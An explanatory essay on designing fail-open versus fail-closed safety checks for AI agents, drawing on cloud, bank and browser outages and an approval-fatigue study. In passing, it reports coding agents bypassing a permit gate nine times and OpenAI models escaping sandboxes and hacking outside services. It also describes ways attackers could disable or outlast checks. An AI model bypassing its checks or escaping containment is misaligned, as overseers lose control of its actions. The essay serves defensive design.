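An operator should decide in advance what each class of action does without an answer. For an agent that handles invoices, the choices could look like this:

| Action | If the check doesn't answer |
|---|---|
| Look up an invoice or the status of a payment | Continue |
| Edit a draft in the agent's own workspace | Continue, and check the result later |
| Repeat an approved payment with its original key | Continue while the approval is valid |
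| Send a new payment or an email to a supplier | Hold, ask the check again, and alert a person before the deadline |
| Change the check or the agent's own permissions | Refuse |

Emergency actions that the operator has authorised in advance are an exception, because they need to work when nothing else does.

Letting reads continue keeps the agent working and lets the harness find out what happened to earlier actions. If a payment has just timed out, for example, a broken fraud classifier shouldn't stop the harness from querying the payment service to see whether the payment went through. But some reads can leak data. A request for a web page can carry customer details in its URL, and reading a confidential file may send its contents to the company that runs the model. Only reads from known sources that expose no new data should skip the check.

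Repeating a payment request with its original idempotency key is a borderline case. The first request already had approval, and holding the repeat would prolong the uncertainty about whether the payment went through without preventing a duplicate. But the repeat may be the request that actually moves the money, so the approval must not have expired or been withdrawn.

A cache of recent decisions can keep an agent working during a short outage. The small open-source project codefly stores approvals for a limited time and refuses if its decision service returns an error. It never stores refusals, which makes sense because a stored refusal would keep blocking the agent after an administrator had corrected its permissions.

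If approvals expire after five minutes, the agent can work through an outage of at most five minutes, but it can also keep using a permission for up to five minutes after someone withdraws it. The five minutes have to count from the original decision, because if each use restarted the clock, a busy agent's approval might never expire.

Caching works for stable rules, such as "this agent may look up invoices", but not for judgements that depend on the situation. Auto mode's classifier, for example, rereads the conversation at each check and blocks a push if the user has said "don't push". An approval stored before that message would let the push through. A stored approval for one payment must not cover another, even one to the same supplier for the same amount.

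The people who repair the check need a route that doesn't depend on it, as the Kubernetes example shows, but the agent must not be able to use that route. Auto mode's classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own interface, because it treats this as the agent changing its own permissions. An administrator's override should require separate credentials, switch off one named check and expire automatically. While that check is off, the harness's fixed limits should stay in force, much as Washington's trains could proceed without speed commands only at 14 mph or less.

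The harness should also record every failure, including which check didn't respond, what action was waiting and whether the harness held the action or let it through. Many refusals may mean that the agent is misbehaving, so the harness should count them separately from failures such as timeouts, which in large numbers mean that the check is broken. codefly also has a "shadow" mode, which allows everything but records what it would have refused. This is useful for trying out new rules, but if an operator forgets to turn it off, the check won't block anything.

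Before relying on any of this, the team should break the check on purpose:

- Shut it down, then delay its reply past the time limit.
- Return an empty reply, a garbled one and an unknown decision.
- Delete the rule for one tool.
- Leave an approval request unanswered, then approve it after it expires.

In each case, the tester should count the payments that reach a fake payment service, because a test of a single function can miss what another layer does with its result. In Gemini CLI, a test that gave the two outer guards an error would have passed, because they blocked on errors. Only a test of the whole path, with the checker's model switched off, would have shown the call going through. The tester should also confirm that reads still work and that an administrator can restore the check while it is down.

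## What stopping costs and why operators choose to fail open

A safety check that is up 99.9% of the time is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If an agent's harness fails closed, the agent can't take any action that needs the check during those minutes. Every extra required check adds downtime, because the harness has to wait if any of them is down. Three such checks that fail independently are all up about 99.7% of the time (0.999³), so the harness has to stop for about 130 minutes a month.

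For a company whose agents make 20,000 writes a day, spread evenly over day and night, the delays look like this:

| Required checks | Time stopped per month | Writes delayed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 minutes | 600 |
| 3 | 130 minutes | 1,800 |
| 10 | 7 hours 10 minutes | 6,000 |

If fail-closed checks share a cloud provider and always fail together, ten of them stop the system no more often than one would. Most real systems are probably between this case and one where the checks fail independently.

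These writes are late, but the harness hasn't sent them yet, so it can release them automatically when the check recovers. Writes with unknown outcomes cost more because a person has to investigate them. If 0.5% of the 20,000 writes end that way, the harness creates 100 holds a day. At 15 minutes each, investigating them takes 25 hours of staff time a day, seven days a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. At the 20 euros per investigation assumed earlier, they cost 2,000 euros a day.

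A team that can barely keep up also has trouble clearing a backlog. Four reviewers working eight hours each can handle 128 holds a day, 28 more than usually arrive. If an outage at one provider leaves 600 more outcomes unknown, the team needs three weeks to catch up, unless the provider can settle them all at once. A manager facing that backlog will be tempted to let the harness guess the outcomes.

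### What Google and Cloudflare decided after their outages

Google Cloud has a component called Service Control that helps check whether each request from a customer's software is authorised and within quota. On 12 June 2025, a policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blanks, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again, and customers around the world received errors.

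After the outage, Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, reproduces the incident report in which Google made this promise. Ventrata's own checkout and payment processing suffered in the outage.

The faulty code dealt with quotas. If a quota check fails open for an hour, some customers use more than their share, which is much less harmful than a worldwide outage. But if an authorisation check fails open, strangers could read a customer's data. Google's promise doesn't distinguish between the two, so an operator who copies it for an agent's payment approvals would be applying a decision about quotas to payments.

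Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks, had two outages in late 2025. On 18 November, its bot-detection software failed after receiving a file it couldn't read, and Cloudflare's network dropped the traffic instead of letting it through without a bot score. The disruption lasted about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a change made while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability caused errors for about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes.

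On the day of the second outage, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" with fail-open error handling, and that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes these decisions as trade-offs between security and reliability, in which engineers exchange one risk for another without eliminating either.

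Cloudflare (2026) eventually adopted a more selective policy than the one it announced. If a service can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no old configuration is available, the service fails open or closed depending on whether running with reduced functions is better than not running. Bot filtering would fail open, which seems right because most website operators would rather have some unwanted bots for two hours than no visitors.

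### Nine hours without settlement at the Bank of England

The Bank of England runs a system called RTGS that moves money between banks' accounts, including the payments for most house purchases. On 20 October 2014 it stopped for about nine hours. Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015) describes in unusual detail the consequences of halting payments when nobody knows which ones have gone through.

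Over the weekend, staff had removed one bank from the system and added another. This exposed hidden defects, and at 06:02 on Monday the settlement process failed. Urgent payments then started settling again by themselves, and staff didn't know why, or how many were settling. At 06:10 they had asked the banks to stop sending payments. At 06:30, believing that urgent payments still worked, they asked the banks to send some, and by 06:45 those were stuck too.

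The Bank decided not to restart anything until it had compared every account balance with what it should have been. It expected this to take 60 to 90 minutes, but it took 165, partly because nobody had prepared for the situation and staff had to write, review and test seven database queries that day. The balances were correct, and the system was open again by 15:15.

At six in the morning, the Bank had no evidence that the balances were right, and restarting with wrong ones could have spread the error through the day's remaining payments. With hindsight, someone could argue that the stop was unnecessary, but the 75 to 105 minutes lost because queries had not been prepared are a better target for criticism.

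The Bank extended the day to 20:00 and settled all 142,759 payments, worth £289.3 billion. Deloitte estimated that around 700 home sales may have been delayed until the next day or later, based on a survey of lawyers with only 157 responses. By March 2015, the Bank had paid nine claims for a total of £4,056.89. That is tiny for a system of this size, but it includes only successful claims and so leaves out other harm, such as families being left outside their new homes with a removal van.

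The Bank had a backup system but chose not to use it. The backup had fewer functions, and nobody had tested switching back from it midweek. Deloitte agreed with the decision but found that switching early could have reduced the effect on the public. An operator who plans to fall back on a second payment provider should also test switching back to the first.

### Why the pressure favours failing open

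People notice a stoppage quickly. Google's engineers were working on theirs within two minutes, and Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes after the December change. The team whose check is down is also clearly responsible for fixing it. A duplicate payment might be found only at the end of the month, when someone compares the bank statement with the invoices, and by then it may look like a bookkeeping error. If a customer paid twice, the customer has to notice and complain.

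Operators also measure downtime and duplicates differently. The Bank of England's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014 BoE's response* gives an availability target of 99.95%. If this covers only the hours when the system is open, roughly ten a day on working days, it allows about 78 minutes of downtime a year, so the 2014 outage used up about seven years of that allowance. An operator could set a similar target for duplicates, but someone would have to search for them, because the monitoring software doesn't count them.

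The benefit of a check is hard to see. When a fraud filter stops a false invoice, no loss appears in the company's accounts, but when the filter breaks and blocks good invoices, suppliers complain. Reviews after outages tend to focus on how the service could have kept running, so most of the resulting changes favor keeping it running. A team can partly correct for this by listing in each review the harmful actions that the check stopped in recent months.

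Sometimes that number is zero, and then the complaints are justified. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate meant to slow down the AI agents that write code for Zabriskie, an app for live-music fans. Each change needed a permit file stating its scope and risk and pointing to evidence that its tests had passed. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. After one repair, the gate regenerated its evidence at every attempt to submit code, then rejected the attempt because a file had changed, so nobody could submit anything.

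When the gate finally worked as designed, it let through a change that added a heart animation and left every page of the app blank. The tests had checked the page while it was still loading, before it crashed. This happened during a concert, when people were using the app. Undoing the change through the normal process would have taken about ten minutes, because the repair also needed a permit and tests. Meiklejohn bypassed the gate and restored an earlier version directly with the hosting company.

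This is one developer's account of one small app, but the gate had two faults that larger organisations can also have. It checked whether the paperwork was complete, which was a poor indication of whether the app worked. It also treated a return to an earlier version like any other change. To address the first fault, Meiklejohn added a test that fails whenever a page raises an unhandled error.

### Two operators that accepted the delay

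Operators sometimes stop despite the pressure to keep running. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and later resumed it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards, such as running models in isolated environments and monitoring them.

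The pause was OpenAI's second in two months. The first, covered in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. By mid-August, smaller training runs had continued, but the largest planned runs were still on hold.

Pausing sets a company back in a race with its competitors. But a training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so the company mostly loses time. OpenAI itself would also have been held responsible for another breakout. An operator has less reason to pause when other people bear the consequences of its duplicates.

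Google made a similar choice on 20 October 2026, when a power failure took down one of its data centres near London. Power was back in the data halls by 08:20 local time, but Google Cloud (2026) reports that engineers held back services while they checked storage devices that had shut down abruptly, and made the cloud services fully available only at 12:11. They accepted a longer recovery for some customers to prevent data loss.

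The company that promised in 2025 to let a policy check fail open kept its storage closed for almost four hours in 2026. These decisions are consistent because serving a request without checking its quota does little lasting damage, while bringing back a damaged disk too early can permanently destroy data.

### Web browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers were dealing with checks that often get no answer long before AI agents existed. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity. If someone steals the site's private key, the owner can have the certificate revoked (cancelled before it expires). The browser can check with the issuing authority whether the certificate is still valid. If no answer arrives, the browser can accept the certificate anyway ("soft-fail", or failing open) or reject it ("hard-fail", or failing closed).

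The engineer Adam Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) explains why all browsers, including Google's Chrome, failed open when they couldn't check whether a site's certificate had been revoked. Hotel wifi networks often required guests to log in on a secure page while blocking the server that could confirm the page's certificate, so a browser that failed closed would have kept guests from logging in. Ordinary network errors would also have made sites fail at random. If every browser had failed closed, an attacker could have taken down many websites by overloading one certificate authority's server.

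But failing open made the check nearly useless against attackers with stolen certificates. To use one, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to the website, and anyone who can do that, such as the owner of a fake wifi hotspot, can usually block the revocation query too. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the certificate. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley likened the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check also added delay, about 0.3 seconds for the median successful query and nearly a second on average.

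Kirk Hall disagreed in a 2017 exchange on an industry mailing list (CA/Browser Forum, *Certificate lifetimes*). He argued that browsers should turn revocation checking back on and continue to fail open, because even if 10% of queries got no answer, users would still be warned about revoked certificates in the other 90% of cases. The reply quoted Langley's comparison of fail-open checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

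The disagreement is about why queries fail. Hall's figure holds if they fail at random, but if attackers cause the failures, the 90% of queries that succeed are mostly ones that no attacker was interested in. Langley accepted that failing open still helped in one situation, checking the signature on a program received by email, because someone who can email a victim can't necessarily block the victim's queries.

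An operator should therefore consider who could make an agent's safety check stop responding. A fraud classifier that fails because its provider has an outage resembles Hall's case, and failing open would expose only the payments made during the outage. But if an outsider can slow the classifier down, for example by sending a 300-page invoice, failing open lets that person bypass it.

Chrome stopped asking certificate authorities about revocation at the moment of use. Instead, Google compiled a list of important revocations each day and sent it to browsers in advance. An attacker then had to block the updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during an attack. However, the list could hold only a small share of all revocations. Langley expected a lasting solution to involve certificates valid for only a few days, or certificates that a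 site had to present with recent confirmation that they had not been revoked. A browser could then reject anything without fresh proof, and a short outage at the authority would do no harm.

### When people approve everything

An operator worried about unreliable software checks might prefer to have a person approve each action. Anthropic tested how well this works in Claude Code before it made the automatic classifier the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

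The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It would have allowed only 6 that testers blocked. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is known as approval fatigue, where people who keep seeing harmless requests stop reading them.

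Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and testers with no project of their own at stake may have been more careless than developers usually are. The experiment concerned coding commands, so the figures don't carry over to a finance clerk approving invoices. Still, the gap is so large that more careful testers would probably have narrowed it without closing it. The classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, so it isn't a complete solution.

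Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a check interrupts people too often, they can turn it off, and it then fails open permanently even if its software always fails closed.

People are more critical when a question is rarer and more substantial. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan contains more to disagree with, but they suggest that a manager will pay more attention to one summary of the day's unusual payments than to a separate prompt for each.

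### When failing open is the better choice

For a check that decides whether an action is allowed, let r be the chance that it would rightly have refused the action, D the damage if the action goes ahead wrongly, and W the cost of making the action wait until the check recovers. Failing open is cheaper on average when

rD < W.

Suppose an online shop can't verify a discount code. If one code in 100 is invalid and costs the shop 10 euros, accepting codes unchecked costs an average of 10 cents per order. If turning a customer away loses 5 euros of profit, the shop should accept the codes. For the invoice agent, suppose one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent and worth 4,000 euros. Paying without the fraud check costs an average of 2 euros per invoice, while paying an hour later costs almost nothing if the bill is due next week, so the harness should wait.

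The value of r can change when an attacker is involved. If the 600 writes in a 43-minute outage were all such invoices, paying them unchecked would lose 1,200 euros on average. But a fraudster who knew the filter was down could submit 50 false invoices in that time and take 200,000 euros. If outsiders can cause an outage or find out about one, the operator should base r on what they might send during it rather than on ordinary traffic.

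Stopping also does damage that a check's owner may not see. Ventrata's customers had no say in how Google handled a blank policy field, but some of their transactions may have failed because of it. Failing closed also helps attackers who want to cause disruption, because they can stop everything behind a check by overloading it. Browser makers gave this as one reason for not rejecting unconfirmed certificates.

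The case for failing open is therefore strong when the check guards against something minor or repairable, nobody can deliberately disable it, and the harness records what it let through. The case is weak for payments to new suppliers, deletions, and messages that can't be recalled. It also doesn't apply to a write with an unknown outcome, because repeating the write can cause the damage. The earlier comparison of duplicates and delays applies there.

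### Making it affordable to fail closed

The easiest improvement is to require fewer checks, and for fewer actions. If only 2,000 of the company's 20,000 daily writes need the fraud classifier, a 43-minute outage delays about 60 writes instead of 600. OpenAI's August pause was similarly narrower than a complete stop. A gate like Meiklejohn's, which stops work without catching the faults that matter, should be repaired or removed.

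Running spare copies of a check also reduces downtime. If two copies are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down for only about 2.6 seconds a month. But copies often fail together. Service Control ran separately in each region, but the same blank fields crashed it everywhere because every copy had the same code and received the same policy within seconds. At the London data centre, the main and standby generator controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so both registered the power as normal.

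An operator should update one copy at a time and watch it before updating the next. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses them if something goes wrong. An operator can also keep the last working version of the rules so that a check can continue after a bad update. Day-old rules are nearly as good as new ones for detecting bots. But old rules need an age limit, because an old list of approved suppliers could allow a payment to one that the company removed this morning because of fraud.

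The harness can also obtain approvals before it needs them, much as a short-lived certificate carries recent proof of its own validity. If the fraud classifier reviews invoices when they arrive and its approval is valid for 24 hours, a one-hour outage won't delay the payments due that day. But as with a cached decision, the harness may act on an approval that someone has since withdrawn, unless it also receives a list of withdrawn approvals.

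Recovery needs planning as well, because everything that was waiting tends to start at once. Google's engineers switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but full recovery in one of its largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all read the same database and overloaded it. Google's remedy is to have each copy wait a random time, and longer after each failure. The Bank of England reopened accounts in a set order, which took 25 minutes. A harness should likewise release held payments gradually, starting with the most urgent, and check that each payment is still due before sending it.

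#### Staffing the review

Most of the 100 holds a day result from the tool contracts. If the payment service accepts idempotency keys and repeating a request settles nine out of ten unknown outcomes, 10 holds remain, which one person can review in two and a half hours. Moving to such a service may cost less than a year of salaries for the review team.

For the rest, the Bank of England's experience suggests preparing the queries in advance, so that a reviewer who opens a hold also sees the matching lines of the bank statement. Shift changes also need care: when staff at the Bank changed over at about 17:00, the incoming staff didn't fully understand which payments their colleagues had made by hand, and the operator of CLS, a system that settles currency trades, thought this had slowed its reconciliation.

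Operators can also borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a harmless fake among the approval requests, such as an invoice with a changed bank account that no payment system will accept. They can use the share of fakes that reviewers catch to judge whether the review is worth its cost. If that share falls during the day, the reviewers need fewer requests or shorter shifts. The company should tell staff that it plants fakes, but not when.

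### Overrides that expire and leave a record

Some stoppages will still do more harm than the risk they prevent, and then people will find a way around the check, so it is better to build a bypass in advance. Google had shipped its new quota code with a "red button", a switch that turned off only the affected part. Engineers had it ready about 25 minutes after the crashes began and applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. Without the switch, they would have had to write and distribute a fix during the outage.

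An override has to work while other things are broken. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both of the company's outages, its own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used Cloudflare's bot test, which was also down. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and rehearsed them with more than 200 people in April 2026. Google's status page was also down during its outage, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes started.

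Operators should also test the override itself. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used an established kill switch to turn off a set of test rules. They had never used it on that type of rule. The switch skipped the rules correctly, but the software then looked for their results, found nothing and returned errors to visitors.

Suppose the fraud classifier fails at two o'clock on a Friday, and the company has to pay its staff by three. The finance manager opens an override for the payroll run only, and a second person confirms it. The override covers payments to accounts that received a salary last month, up to the total on the approved payroll, and expires automatically at three. The harness records who opened the override, why, and every payment that used it. When the classifier recovers, it checks those payments, and someone follows up on any it would have refused.

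The agent must not be able to activate an override itself, or to request one so often that people stop reading the requests. For the most serious cases, Claude Code has a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, that its classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the software should have its own quick route, since Meiklejohn needed to do this during the concert. The route can be limited to versions that have already run without problems. Operators still need to check that the old version works with the current data and settings, because the rollback at Knight Capital spread the fault to seven more servers.

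An override can also create the duplicates that the hold was meant to prevent. While RTGS was down, Bank of England staff used a manual procedure to complete urgent payments into CLS. When RTGS restarted, CLS received 22 duplicate payments or payment instructions and had to find out which involved real money. The same thing can happen if an employee pays a held invoice through the bank's website and the harness later releases its own request. The override form should therefore cancel the waiting request before the employee pays. If the harness has already sent that request, paying by hand is as risky as a blind retry.

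Finally, someone should read the log. If people use the same override every week, the check it bypasses is too unreliable or too broad, and the team should fix that check before the override becomes routine.
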